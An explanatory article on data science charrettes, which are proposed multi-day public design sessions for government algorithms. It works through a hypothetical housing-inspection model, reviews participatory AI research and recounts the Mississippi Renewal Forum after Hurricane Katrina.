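# Data science charrettes: public design sessions for government algorithms

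## What a charrette is, and what has to be decided about a government algorithm

A charrette is an intensive meeting, often lasting several days, at which designers and the people affected by their work draw up a plan together. Town planners use it for neighbourhoods, streets and public buildings. A data science charrette would apply the same format to an algorithm that a public agency runs, such as a program that ranks buildings for inspection or assigns children to schools. Residents, officials and data scientists would leave the meeting with a specification of the algorithm. The idea is still mostly a proposal. Several public bodies have tried parts of it, but no known government programme carries the name.

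### The format

*Charrette* is French for "cart". In the nineteenth century, a cart went round the École des Beaux-Arts in Paris at the end of term to collect the architecture students' models and drawings. Students who worked up to the last minute were said to be working *en charrette*, "in the cart". The expression came to mean any rush of design work before a deadline, and planners later applied it to public meetings held under similar pressure.

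The National Charrette Institute, a training body at Michigan State University, teaches a three-phase process. Preparation takes between six weeks and nine months. Organisers collect the base data the designers will need and identify the people who have to attend, including officials who can approve the plan and anyone likely to block it. The charrette itself runs for four to seven days in a studio on or near the site, and opens with a public meeting about what people want. The design team draws several alternatives, shows them, hears objections, and then redraws and shows them again. The institute's version has three such rounds. In the final phase, the team tests and refines the plan and presents it at another public meeting, typically within four to six weeks.

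People get a response faster in a charrette than at an ordinary public hearing. Someone who objects to a road on Tuesday can see a drawing without it on Thursday, and how the change affects the bus route. The institute does not count a one-day workshop as a charrette, or a brainstorming session that ends before anyone has checked whether the plan would work.

An obvious weakness of charrettes is that few people can give up most of a week, so the groups tend to be small, and those who come may not represent their neighbours. But people can also use charrettes for problems whose solutions can't be drawn. In 1971, Durham, North Carolina, held one on racial tension over the desegregation of its schools.

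### Building an algorithm: which homes to inspect

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a city has 20,000 rental buildings and enough inspectors to visit 1,500 a year. The housing department wants to inspect the dangerous buildings first, so it asks its data scientists for a predictive model.

They begin with a table of past records. Each row is one building in one year. The columns hold facts such as the building's age, its past violations and the number of calls to the city's complaints line. One further column holds the outcome that the model should learn to predict, for instance whether an inspector recorded a serious violation in the following twelve months. A simple model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results:

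score = (w₁ × age) + (w₂ × past violations) + (w₃ × complaints) + …

In training, software compares the scores with what happened and adjusts the weights until the total error over all the rows is as small as possible. The data scientists then try the model on records they kept back, because a model can fit old rows closely and still do badly on new ones. If the results satisfy them, the department scores this year's buildings, sorts the list and sends inspectors to the top 1,500. More elaborate methods replace the weighted sum with something harder to interpret, but the steps are much the same.

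The designers of an optimising algorithm write down an objective, which is a quantity to make as large or as small as possible, and a set of constraints that any answer must obey. The software then searches the permitted answers for the best one it can find. For a plan of the inspectors' week, the objective might be to minimise total driving time, and one constraint might be an eight-hour day. The algorithm uses past records only as inputs, because it has no past outcome to learn.

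In a chapter of the World Bank's *Government Analytics Handbook*, Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues warn officials that the choice of performance indicator, training data and algorithm may substantially alter a model's results. They call for close collaboration between engineers, subject experts and the agency that will use the model. A charrette would add residents to this group and present them with four decisions: the training data, the target outcome, the action and the evaluation.

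### The four decisions

The training data are the past records from which a model learns. Choosing them means choosing which people or places to include (the rows) and which facts about them the model may use (the columns). If inspectors have mostly visited one side of the city, the records will show few violations on the other side, and the model will score that side as safe. *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (Eaglin, 2017) documents similar choices in the tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission drew its data from four of the state's 67 counties, and the developers of Ohio's tools drew theirs from 14 of 88. Statistics can test whether defendants elsewhere in the state resemble the ones in the data, but they can't settle whether it is just for a judge elsewhere to rely on those data when passing sentence.

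The target outcome is the quantity that an algorithm predicts, maximizes or minimizes. The housing department cares about hazards, but nobody has a record of every hazard, and what the department does have is a record of complaints. A recorded quantity that stands in for the one people care about is called a proxy, and this proxy depends on who complains. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are dangerous. Tenants in the north complain about 60 of the dangerous buildings. Tenants in the south are more afraid of eviction and complain about only 20. A model that predicts these complaints perfectly will miss 40 dangerous buildings in the north and 80 in the south.

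Sentencing tools have the same difficulty. Eaglin found that most of them count a new arrest as reoffending, even if prosecutors declined to bring a charge. The team behind Ohio's tools chose arrest largely because following cases to a later stage would have required a longer study. That is a reasonable motive for an engineer, but using arrest data can put a tool in conflict with the law where it is used. Indiana bars judges from considering acquittals at sentencing, yet it permits risk tools that count past arrests. Designers also have to choose a time span. Ohio's tools predict reoffending within one year, while a Canadian tool predicts violent offending within five.

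The action is what an official does with the output. A high score can lead to an inspection, a fine or the offer of a repair loan. A mistaken score does different harm in each case, so the cut-off also depends on the action. Let p be the chance that a building has a serious hazard, and suppose the city judges that missing a hazard is k times as bad as wasting a visit. A visit is then worthwhile when p × k is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 1/(k + 1). If a missed hazard is nine times as bad, inspectors should visit wherever the chance exceeds 10 per cent. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent. Data can help to estimate p, but k is a moral judgement. Virginia's legislature made a judgement of this kind when it asked for a tool that would recommend the lowest-risk 25 per cent of low-level offenders for diversion from prison. Elsewhere, according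 to Eaglin, agencies can simply accept the developer's default cut-offs.

Evaluation covers the tests, measures and comparisons people use to decide whether the algorithm works and for whom. In the two districts above, the model would score perfectly on a test against complaint records. A test against a random sample of buildings would expose the gap, but it would send some inspectors to places that are probably fine. Somebody also has to choose which definition of fairness to satisfy and which to give up. One definition requires equal error rates across groups, and another requires that a given score mean the same level of risk in every group. As Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke (2026) point out in *A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness*, researchers have shown that in many real cases an algorithm cannot satisfy several such definitions at once.

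Technical expertise still matters. A model learns little from an outcome that rarely occurs, so residents who want to predict fatal fires may need a data scientist to tell them that the city has had too few to train a model on.

### Who proposed joining the two

The phrase "data science charrette" has no clear originator. The idea behind it has several sources, and they want different things.

Eaglin, a law professor, argued that developers now make these choices, often in private companies, with little guidance from law and a strong interest in cheap and plentiful data. She proposed public notice and comment during development, public hearings and votes on which tool to adopt, and statutes that define recidivism for prediction. All of these measures first require disclosure, but when the journalism professor Nicholas Diakopoulos asked state agencies for documents on their risk tools, nine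 states refused, saying that a private company owned the information.

Her best evidence that public input can alter a model comes from Pennsylvania, where the sentencing commission published its work in progress and invited comment. Its researchers had found that the county a defendant came from strongly predicted reoffending, and they included it in the model. The commission removed it after public criticism, although a 2015 report by its own researchers had recommended keeping it. Public input therefore changed the training data at the drafting stage, but the change affected only one variable in one tool, and the commission could have ignored the critics.

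Eaglin admits that public input would slow development, leave fewer tools available and might make predictions less accurate by the developers' measure. She replies that a tool reflecting what a community means by risk is accurate in a more important sense. This only partly answers the objection, because a tool that predicts arrests less accurately will give a judge a worse estimate of how likely a new arrest is, even if the community approves of it. The stronger defence is that some accuracy is worth giving up, and that the public should decide how much.

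A later revision of *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018), which refers to events of 2020, lists charrettes as one way of designing with communities. It also lists participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a public budget, and co-production, in which residents and officials do the work jointly. Green argues that data scientists already shape who gets what, so claiming neutrality only favours present arrangements. Choosing worthier projects does not solve this, because well-meaning experts would still be shaping society without open deliberation or accountability.

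The essay lists charrettes but doesn't describe how to run one. It does add a question missing from the four decisions, whether anyone should build the algorithm at all. Residents of the invented city might say that it needs more inspectors, or protection for tenants who complain, instead of an algorithm. A meeting that starts with the choice of training data skips that question.

### Wicked problems and public meetings

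Gosciak and colleagues, three researchers at Cornell, draw further on planning theory and treat fairness in algorithms as a "wicked problem". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber proposed the term in 1973 for problems unlike the "tame" ones of science and engineering. They listed ten marks of a wicked problem, and the Cornell paper applies all ten to mortgage lending. People cannot agree on how to define the problem, since some call a lending algorithm fair if it treats applicants who differ only in race the same way, while others want it to correct for past exclusion. The work has no natural end, because unbiased predictions may leave the racial gap in home ownership unchanged. Solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Each attempt also has consequences that nobody can fully undo, such as the years lost by a family that loses its house because of a bad prediction.

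A charrette can rely on trial and error despite that last mark, because its trials happen on paper, before anyone has to live with the result. Gosciak and colleagues observe that designers of school-assignment algorithms can easily simulate outcomes under a range of conditions, and they compare these simulations to a planner's sketches. This ease of simulation is probably the best practical reason to think charrettes would work for algorithms. A data scientist can often retrain a small model overnight and return in the morning with a new list of buildings.

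The Cornell paper presents the history of urban planning as a warning. Planners in the mid-twentieth century saw their field as a science of objectives and measurements, and under urban renewal American local governments cleared whole neighbourhoods and displaced low-income residents of colour. Later theorists studied what planners can do when people disagree and have unequal power. One of them, John Forester, called his approach critical pragmatism. The paper draws four recommendations for data scientists from it: to revise their framing of a problem as they work, to hold deliberative public meetings, to listen critically while looking for creative settlements, and to share detailed accounts of their practice. In deliberative meetings, people give reasons, hear others and may change their views.

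They want public meetings to be a political process for people who disagree deeply, which they distinguish from co-design. They say that most participatory projects in machine learning rely on interviews or group discussions instead. They admire one of their cases, a system that helps activists find news reports of feminicide, but its partners broadly agreed from the start. A critical pragmatist might also have approached the news organisations and government bodies that the project left out.

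Gosciak and colleagues are equally dissatisfied with notice and comment, one of Eaglin's main remedies. Federal regulators of mortgage lending already ask for written comments and then decide for themselves, a process the group calls detached and transactional. That seems a little harsh given Pennsylvania, where criticism did get a factor removed. Still, written objections can get a factor removed more easily than they can get opponents to agree on a target outcome. A charrette falls between the two positions. It is a design session, which is not quite what Gosciak and colleagues ask for, but its successive drafts would give people in conflict something definite to argue about.

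The paper is theoretical and does not claim that critical pragmatism will solve the open problems of fairness. It also acknowledges limits to the analogy with planning, which tends to be local and public, whereas a company may care mainly about cost and scale. According to the paper, its advice should work best where the parties have some commitment to a fairer algorithm and disagree about how to get one. This is a large restriction because it leaves out agencies that would rather change nothing. The paper also notes that people with more money and education tend to take part more, and it suggests financial support and simpler procedures as partial remedies.

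Planning scholars have made harsher criticisms of Forester's tradition. They say it is indifferent to structural power, assumes planners are neutral and benevolent, presents Western theories as universal, and assumes consensus is desirable. Forester wrote a good deal about power, so the first criticism applies less to him than to others, though some critics think he still neglects its structural side. The criticism about consensus is directly relevant to charrettes, which aim for a single plan. Landlords and tenants may agree on a specification because it is good, or because the tenants are tired by the fourth day. One alternative is an older proposal from the planner Paul Davidoff, who wanted planners to help each group, including the poorer ones, produce its own plan for comparison with the official one. Rival specifications of an algorithm would be cheaper to produce than rival plans for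 a district.

### Consultation and delegated power

A charrette sets how quickly designers respond to the public, but it doesn't determine whether anyone has to follow the result. Planners still use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation to describe how much power the public has over a decision. On the lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials manage the public instead of listening to it. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may learn things and speak, but officials still make the decision. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

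Researchers have applied Arnstein's ladder to algorithms. *The urban right to AI* (2026) cites her for the aim of moving beyond "extractive consultation", in which an agency collects residents' views but gives them no part in shaping the result. American officials have adopted a broader term, participatory algorithm design, which was the subject of an online federal event in July 2024. The event overview in *Open Government in Action* (2024), from the US General Services Administration, lists academics and officials from San José, San Antonio and Allegheny County. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (2025), which discusses the event, warns that borrowed methods of participation can lead to "pseudo-participation".

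The two rungs that matter most for judging a charrette are consultation and delegated power. In consultation, the public gives its views and officials may ignore them. Under delegated power, the public's decision on a stated matter binds the agency. A housing department that promises to consider the residents' choice of target outcome is consulting them. If it commits beforehand to training the model on whatever outcome they choose, it has delegated that one decision and kept the other three.

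## How a data science charrette would run, with a worked example

Any step-by-step description of a data science charrette has to be pieced together. Agencies and researchers have already tried some of the steps on algorithms, such as paying residents for their time, explaining a model in plain language and publishing trial results for comment. Other steps, most importantly rebuilding the design overnight between public reviews, come from urban charrettes, and it is a guess that they would work for algorithms.

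In this invented example, a city can afford 600 housing inspections a year and has two areas with 10,000 homes each. In Area A, 10 per cent of homes have a serious hazard, and residents report 40 per cent of these hazards to the city's hotline. In Area B, 20 per cent of homes have a serious hazard, but residents report only 10 per cent of them. Nobody at the meeting knows these rates when it begins, but they do know that the hotline took 400 complaints from Area A last year and 200 from Area B.

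### Before the meeting

The housing department first publishes a written promise covering whether it will delegate each of the four decisions to residents, consult them on it or keep it closed, and why. The limit of 600 visits might be closed because the council has already set the budget, while residents' choice of target outcome might be binding. The promise should also cover whether residents can reject the algorithm altogether, and how the city would choose homes to inspect if they did.

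This step is an inference from urban charrettes, whose organisers make sure that officials who can approve a plan attend. The timing has more direct support. According to *The urban right to AI*, people tend to find participation tokenistic when it begins after designers have fixed the objectives and datasets.

The organisers next recruit participants. The American Planning Association's *Crafting Charrettes That Transform Communities* recommends an intense effort to identify everyone whose life the outcome will affect, and to listen to them before any design begins. AI projects tend to recruit more casually. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects that involved the public or other stakeholders. Researchers usually recruited participants themselves, most often through organisations, and many projects left out details of the process. All five AI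 researchers interviewed for the paper relied heavily on personal networks. One warned that recruiting too close to home means "just talking to the same people with the same interests". Cold outreach reaches beyond these networks but often fails; another interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without finding a partner.

If the department in the invented city invites people who have used the hotline, two thirds of them will come from A, where most calls come from. It would do better to send invitations to addresses picked at random in both areas, and to ask a tenants' group in B to fill some additional places. The session should also include landlords and inspectors.

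Participants should also be able to afford to come. Kuo, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, paid people $60, an amount county staff had recommended, for sessions averaging 108 minutes. At that hourly rate, paying thirty residents for twenty hours each would cost the city about $20,000. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations also need money for their own staff and for the extra coordination. Erin Dalton, who directs human services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, advised agencies to put these costs in a project's core budget, according to the General Services Administration's (GSA) published notes on its 2024 event.

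The data scientists must also prepare by cleaning the records, removing names and writing the code so that a change to the data or the objective takes hours instead of weeks. No documented case shows how much work this would be, and for a large or badly kept database it might be most of the cost.

### The first evening: choosing the data

The first session would be a public workshop, as at an urban charrette, but about the records. Organizers would show residents a few sample rows and a chart of complaints by area, explain how a phone call becomes a row in the table, and ask who is missing from the data. By the end of the evening, residents should have listed the records to use, the records to leave out, and the gaps to fill.

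Kuo and colleagues have tested a way of giving such an account. They studied a county's algorithm for deciding who gets priority for housing. It uses government records to predict whether a homeless person will, over the next year, make more than four emergency room visits, enter hospital for mental health care or go to jail. The county had explained its design in long technical reports. The researchers turned these into eight short comic strips, one for each part of the system, such as its purpose, its data and its testing. Each strip set up a design choice and left a panel blank for participants to say what they would do. The researchers then revealed what the county had done. This format let people who read with difficulty take part, and let participants form a view before they heard the county's.

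In the invented city, the first draft of the algorithm is a simple rule that divides the visits in proportion to complaints. A has twice as many complaints as B, so it gets 400 visits and B gets 200. The hotline keeps callers anonymous and records only the area they call from, so inspectors pick homes at random within each area. (With addresses, they could go straight to all 600 homes with a reported hazard, although another 2,400 hazards would still be waiting for someone to find them.) On average, the inspectors will find

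(400 × 0.10) + (200 × 0.20) = 40 + 40 = 80 hazards.

A tenant from B objects that people there don't call, because they are afraid of their landlords. This is useful knowledge that the table of complaints doesn't contain, but it can't tell anyone how many hazards B has. For that the city needs other data. Suppose a data scientist remembers a survey from a few years ago, in which inspectors visited homes picked by lot and found hazards in about 10 per cent of those in A and 20 per cent of those in B. This suggests roughly 1,000 hazardous homes in A and 2,000 in B. The same proportional rule now sends 200 inspectors' visits to A and 400 to B, and they find about 100 hazards:

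(200 × 0.10) + (400 × 0.20) = 20 + 80 = 100.

With the same rule and the same number of visits, better records alone have raised the number of hazards found by a quarter. If the city had no survey, the participants should end the evening by requesting one.

### The next days: drafting the target outcome

The participants then split into small groups, each with a data scientist, and write down what they want the algorithm to achieve. The data scientists turn each group's wishes into an objective and constraints, run the model overnight and bring back the results. For this decision, residents compare the consequences of several rival targets and produce one written target, with any limits they want on it.

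Let *a* be the number of visits to A, so that B gets 600 − *a*. The expected number of hazards found is

0.10*a* + 0.20(600 − *a*) = 120 − 0.10*a*.

Every ten visits moved from B to A therefore cost one hazard. The data scientists could put these drafts on the wall:

| Draft target | Visits to A | Visits to B | Hazards found | Chance of a visit for a hazardous home in A | In B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
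| Follow complaints | 400 | 200 | 80 | 4% | 2% |
| Give every home the same chance | 300 | 300 | 90 | 3% | 3% |
| Follow estimated hazards | 200 | 400 | 100 | 2% | 4% |
| Find the most hazards, with at least 100 visits to A | 100 | 500 | 110 | 1% | 5% |
| Find the most hazards | 0 | 600 | 120 | 0% | 6% |

As the last row shows, an instruction to find as many hazards as possible sends every inspector to B and leaves about 1,000 hazardous homes in A with no chance of a visit. The instruction sounds uncontroversial until people see this result. With no other instruction, the software would send everyone to B even if the hazard rates were 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. Landlords in A would also soon notice that nobody was inspecting their properties, which might make the 10 per cent figure out of date.

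Counting hazards also gives a loose handrail the same weight as a leaking gas boiler. If residents judged a typical hazard in A to be more than twice as serious as one in B, the same calculation would assign every inspector to A. How to weigh hazards is a moral judgement, as is the cut-off for a visit. Suppose the groups settle on the fourth row, which guarantees A 100 visits but means finding ten fewer hazards.

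To get there, the charrette follows the planners' cycle of drafts and public reviews, which Michigan State University's *The Zen of Charrettes* describes in more detail. The design team pins its drawings to the wall, and people judge each one against measures they have agreed on. Organisers often invite unhappy participants to the studio the next day to talk one to one. By the last review, according to the same article, up to 70 per cent of those present may have come before. That helps them follow the argument, but newcomers may find the main choices already made.

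The National Charrette Institute's *Why does a charrette have to last multiple days* calls for at least a day between reviews. The calculation above would take seconds, but a model that has millions of records or is controlled by a private company might not fit this timetable. Without a working model, as in Boston's public meetings on school start times, residents can only react to principles.

The closest documented precedent for showing drafts of an algorithm and revising them comes from the US Census Bureau. To protect people's privacy, the bureau adds small random errors to the statistics it publishes. More error gives more privacy but less accuracy. Between 2019 and 2023 the bureau released eight sets of demonstration data and used the responses to adjust the algorithm's settings, according to the GSA notes. So the cycle of draft, comment and revision can work for a technical system,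 but a charrette would have only four or five days for a process that took the bureau four years.

If the groups still disagree at the end, they need a way to decide. The organizers could have participants vote on the finished drafts, or combine individual votes into a single rule, as a project in Pittsburgh did for food donations.

### Fines or repair grants

So far the city has decided only where to look. To help choose what action to take, residents should see what would happen to a landlord and a tenant after each kind of visit, along with the costs. They should then write a rule for what officials do when they find a hazard, and a list of things officials may not do with the results.

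The fourth draft finds about 110 hazards. Suppose half of the landlords who receive a fine repair the hazard within a year. Fining all 110 landlords would then lead to 55 repairs. Suppose also that 80 per cent of landlords who receive a repair grant do the work, but the city has money for only 60 grants. Grants alone would then lead to 48 repairs. If the city gave out all 60 grants and fined the other 50 landlords, it could expect 48 + 25 = 73 repairs.

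The choice of action can also affect which target the group should choose. If the city relies on grants alone, the money runs out after 60 hazards. The original complaint-based plan finds 80 hazards and the other plan finds 120, so both lead to the same 48 repairs. After two days of arguing over how to find more hazards, the group would learn that finding more wouldn't lead to more repairs, and that it should ask the council for a larger fund or change the target to repairs.

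Fines and grants may also change next year's data. A landlord who has paid a fine may raise the rent, or try to evict a tenant suspected of calling the hotline, and the neighbours may then stop calling. Grants could instead encourage more calls. These are plausible guesses, which the city could check by tracking the number of complaints in each area.

Residents may care more about this decision than about the other three. Allegheny County ran a project to identify children at high risk of abuse so it could offer their families support. At the 2024 event, Dalton said the county had tried to simplify the model, but that this did little to build trust. People wanted to know how the service would treat the children, and whether it would meet needs such as nappies and meals. An agency that lets residents discuss only the model may be offering them the part they find least important.

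### How to tell whether it works

For the evaluation, residents see what different tests can detect and what each would cost. They then choose a short list of measures, the number of visits to set aside for testing, and a result that would make the city stop using the algorithm.

As long as inspectors choose homes at random within each area, what they find represents the whole area. If the city adds a model that scores individual homes by age and past violations, inspectors will visit the homes with high scores, and their findings will no longer represent the area. The usual remedy is to reserve some visits for homes chosen at random.

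Suppose the group reserves 30 random visits in each area. The inspectors can expect to find about 3 hazards in A and 6 in B. If they found exactly those numbers, the usual 95 per cent ranges for the true hazard rates would run from about 3 to 26 per cent in A and from about 10 to 37 per cent in B, overlapping for most of their length. With so few visits, chance would lead the inspectors to find at least as many hazards in A as in B almost one time in five, even though B's true hazard rate is twice A's.

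For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, the city needs about 200 random visits in each area, or 400 of its 600 inspections. It could instead pool 30 results a year from each area, but that would take nearly seven years, and the housing would change in the meantime. A better option is to delay the scoring model for a year, make 200 visits in A and 400 in B, and keep choosing the homes at random. The city would still find about 100 hazards, ten fewer than under the plan the residents preferred, and would have enough visits in each area for the test.

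Residents can't be expected to know any of this beforehand, but they can say how sure they want to be and how many hazards they would give up to be that sure. A statistician can then calculate how many visits that requires.

Members of the public can also help run the tests. San Antonio built a chatbot to answer questions about construction, and some of its first answers were wrong, such as advice to contact the mayor. The city invited people to try the chatbot in a trial environment and used their feedback to correct it. However, wrong answers from a chatbot are much easier to notice than homes that an inspector never visited.

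### The signed record and the return meeting

An urban charrette ends with a plan for the public to confirm, and the City of San Diego notes that follow-up meetings then refine it. A data science charrette would adapt these steps as its signed record and return meeting.

The record should give the option chosen for each of the four decisions, the reasons, any objections and the version of the data the group used. The head of the department signs it. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* describes a partial precedent in Boston, where the city's *Smart City Playbook* documented which changes to project plans came from public input.

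*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, a "participation ledger" that software can read. Each entry links a participant's contribution to a change in the system, and links that change to a test that anyone can rerun on later versions. The ledger also records what participants consented to and how they were paid. In the invented city, the guarantee for A would become a test that counts the visits on each new inspection list and fails if A has fewer than 100. If a new contractor dropped the guarantee three years later, the test would catch it.

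Mushkani reviewed four urban AI projects and found that they recorded participation mostly as narrative, with few clear links from a contribution to a change. The ledger is still a specification, with a plan for evaluating it in practice. It could show that an agency has broken a promise, but someone would still need the power to act. Mushkani suggests "capability vouchers", which would let authorised community representatives pause part of a system within an organisation that has agreed to accept the vouchers. A city could also write the commitments into its contract with whoever builds the software.

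The return meeting might take place a year later. The department would report the visits, hazards, repairs and complaints in each area, along with any departures from the record. There is good reason to fix the date in advance, because even a well-specified algorithm could fall out of use. Three of the five researchers interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that algorithms they had built for nonprofit partners were no longer in use, because the researchers had moved on or the organisations had changed how they collected data.

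### How much participants get to decide now

Few AI projects have offered people decisions like these four. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) is the main evidence. It covers 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods, and interviews with 12 of the researchers behind them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them comment on the type of model, the facts it used, its objective or its cut-offs. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

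Delgado and colleagues concluded that most projects consult people on details and leave the main decisions to designers. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Interviewees often wanted to do more and blamed a lack of time and money.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, but the survey covered only projects that had set out to design an AI system. If residents had talked an agency out of building one, there might have been no paper to include.

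A newer count had partly different results. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) assembled records of 131 participatory AI projects, most of them begun since 2018, and noted the stages at which people took part. A project could count under several stages.

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
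| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

Delgado and colleagues found only eight projects in which participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose, while Mushkani found 85 that involved people in defining the problem. The difference is not good evidence of progress since 2023, because the two surveys selected their projects differently. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, searched mainly in English and German, and warns that the collection is not a census. Yet even among these projects, few involved people in building the model. A data science charrette would involve them at that stage, at least for an evening review.

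### Can laypeople decide technical matters?

Officials sometimes answer that residents couldn't make these decisions. Deng, Eslami and Holstein (2023), in *Towards "Anytime, Anywhere" Community Learning and Engagement*, call the claim that people are "not technical enough" an excuse, because many of the decisions are about policy. The inspection example supports them on the choice of target outcome, where the mathematics takes one line and the argument is about fairness to A. It supports them less on the evaluation, where a sensible person could easily settle on 30 visits.

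The comic strips provide some direct evidence that people without AI expertise can give useful feedback on the housing algorithm, which many in the county government had doubted. Kuo and colleagues showed the strips to 21 people, of whom 12 were or had been homeless, five worked for nonprofit services and four worked for the county. Participants made specific criticisms of the algorithm's objective, the data, and design choices in the model. County workers also described systematic errors they had seen in its scores. Staff had apparently been competent to discuss the county's old paper assessment. One service provider recalled that they used to discuss its questions at least once a year, and said that they no longer had that chance.

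In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) built an interactive tool that explains eight mathematical definitions of fairness. They gave it to 18 people with no knowledge of AI, who used it to examine a model that rates people's credit. One definition requires that people in different groups have the same chance of a good rating. Another requires this only among people who really are good risks. Participants could look at individual cases, see which definitions the model did not meet and question its predictions. Each person first worked alone, ranking three favourite definitions and saying how close to equal the results had to be. They then met in teams to negotiate a shared choice. The researchers report that the process helped people express and negotiate their preferences.

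These studies are evidence that laypeople can contribute something to technical design, but not that they choose well. Both were small. Kuo and colleagues asked for criticism of a finished system, which is easier than specifying a new one, and the credit ratings came from a research scenario in which the choice affected nobody. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* acknowledges that there is limited evidence that participatory design leads to responsible AI.

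The studies also point to a problem with putting everyone in one room, as a charrette does. Kuo and colleagues met people one at a time because they expected that homeless people might not speak freely in front of others, and because of the imbalance of power between homeless people and county workers. They passed comments between the groups anonymously. In the invented city, a charrette would ask tenants who are too frightened to phone a hotline to speak in front of their landlords. The organisers could keep some of the protection of Kuo's approach by holding private sessions in the weeks before and pinning the anonymous comments to the wall on the first evening.

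Five days may also be too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establish data collaboratives to foster meaningful public involvement* proposes that agency staff and members of the public study an agency's data together, meeting perhaps every other week for a year or more. Members would receive stipends, childcare and transport. They would not have to agree on anything or make formal recommendations, so they would have time to understand the data but would not decide how to use it. A city could have a year-long group examine the records, then hold a charrette to decide what to do with them. Group members who attended the charrette would know much more than their neighbours, so the organisers would have to keep them from taking it over.

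## Urban charrettes: the Mississippi coast after Hurricane Katrina

Planners have run charrettes long enough for people to check what became of the plans. At one of the largest, the Mississippi Renewal Forum of October 2005, more than 200 design professionals and community leaders spent about a week drawing up plans for rebuilding eleven coastal towns and cities. Some of their ideas led to lasting changes on the coast, but the towns built much less than the organisers had hoped.

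### Eleven towns in a week

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. It killed 238 people in Mississippi (Carrier Management, 2025) and left about 60,000 homes destroyed or uninhabitable (Cosper, *Time-Honored Versus Bigger and Better*). Governor Haley Barbour set up a recovery commission under Jim Barksdale, a former head of the software company Netscape. The commission turned to Andrés Duany, a Miami architect and a leader of New Urbanism, a movement that favours compact, walkable neighbourhoods over suburbs built around the car. Barbour heard the proposal on 12 September and told Duany to go ahead. The charrette opened at a hotel in Biloxi on 11 October.

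The *Summary Report* issued that November by the Congress for the New Urbanism, the movement's national organisation, describes the participants. The organisation recruited 110 professionals from around the country, and almost as many came from Mississippi. The governor's commission chose the community representatives who joined them. Each town had its own team, and seven more teams covered specialist subjects such as transport and flooding. Days of meetings alternated with days of drawing. Some meetings took place in the towns, and for others residents and officials came to the hotel and talked over the drawing tables. The Knight Foundation, a charity tied to the company that owned Biloxi's newspaper, paid for most of the charrette, and Barksdale also contributed. The Mississippi Renewal Forum's *Moss Point Rebuilding & Renewal*, a presentation for one of the eleven towns, notes that the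 charrette used no public funds.

Residents could react to particular proposals, such as one to move a freight railway and run passenger trains along its route. PBS (2005) reported that at a packed meeting in Gulfport, a woman who lived one block from the line worried that the change would bring more traffic to her community.

The teams produced a plan for each town, a plan for the region and ten draft building codes. These were "form-based" codes, which regulate the size, shape and position of buildings more than their use, so a corner shop might be legal on a street of houses. Designers also promoted the Katrina Cottage, a small, storm-resistant house meant to replace the unpopular trailers that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave to people who had lost their homes.

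The Forum's proposals were not binding, so it was a form of consultation, although an unusually intense one. Barksdale wrote that citizens could decide what worked best for them once they had seen the completed plans, and a town's elected officials had to approve any new code.

### What the towns adopted and built

Interest in the codes was high at first. By 2006, four communities had taken steps towards adopting one and only Biloxi seemed to have largely declined, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Smart Growth and Rebuilding the Mississippi Gulf Coast*. Pass Christian wanted to make its code compulsory everywhere. The Congress for the New Urbanism's *Mississippi considers new codes while battling DOT* reported that most local officials preferred an optional version, which let developers either use the new code and get faster approval or stay with the old zoning. An optional code is easier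 to pass, but it lets any developer ignore the plan.

Only some of the towns adopted form-based codes, according to the organisers' own twentieth-anniversary account, the Congress for the New Urbanism's *Mississippi Renewal Forum, historic planning event, shaped the coast*. It presents Ocean Springs as a success, with a new code and several further plans. In Bay St. Louis, a local architect reported that the city had carried out most of the recommendations, including new pavements, greenways and a ditch that became a duck pond. Duany put the number of cottages built for the coast at 2,400. Many became permanent homes, although FEMA's rules did not allow emergency housing to be used that way. The cottages had an advantage over most of the Forum's ideas because Mississippi received $281 million in federal money to replace the trailers.

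The more ambitious plans did badly. Two years after the storm, large planned communities were still stalled while architects made progress on small plots, according to Architect's *Mississippi Renewal Forum*. Brown (2010), who had attended the Forum, reviewed the results after five years in *Katrina's Fifth Anniversary*. He could cite the cottages and the idea of form-based codes, but no finished town and no full recovery in the poorest neighbourhoods. He called it "delusional" to have expected shattered towns to carry out such a long list. A decade after Katrina, rebuilding on Gulfport's beachfront was still so slow that the city began offering tax breaks to people who built near the water.

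Some of the reasons had little to do with the quality of the designs. The Atlanta Fed pointed out that the flattened coast still belonged to thousands of separate owners, most of whom wanted to get out of temporary housing and rebuild. Under new flood maps, some buildings might also have had to stand as high as 15 feet off the ground, where shops would be of little use to people walking past. Duany estimated that raising an 800-square-foot house by 12 feet would cost $30,000 to $50,000, which few people on the coast could pay.

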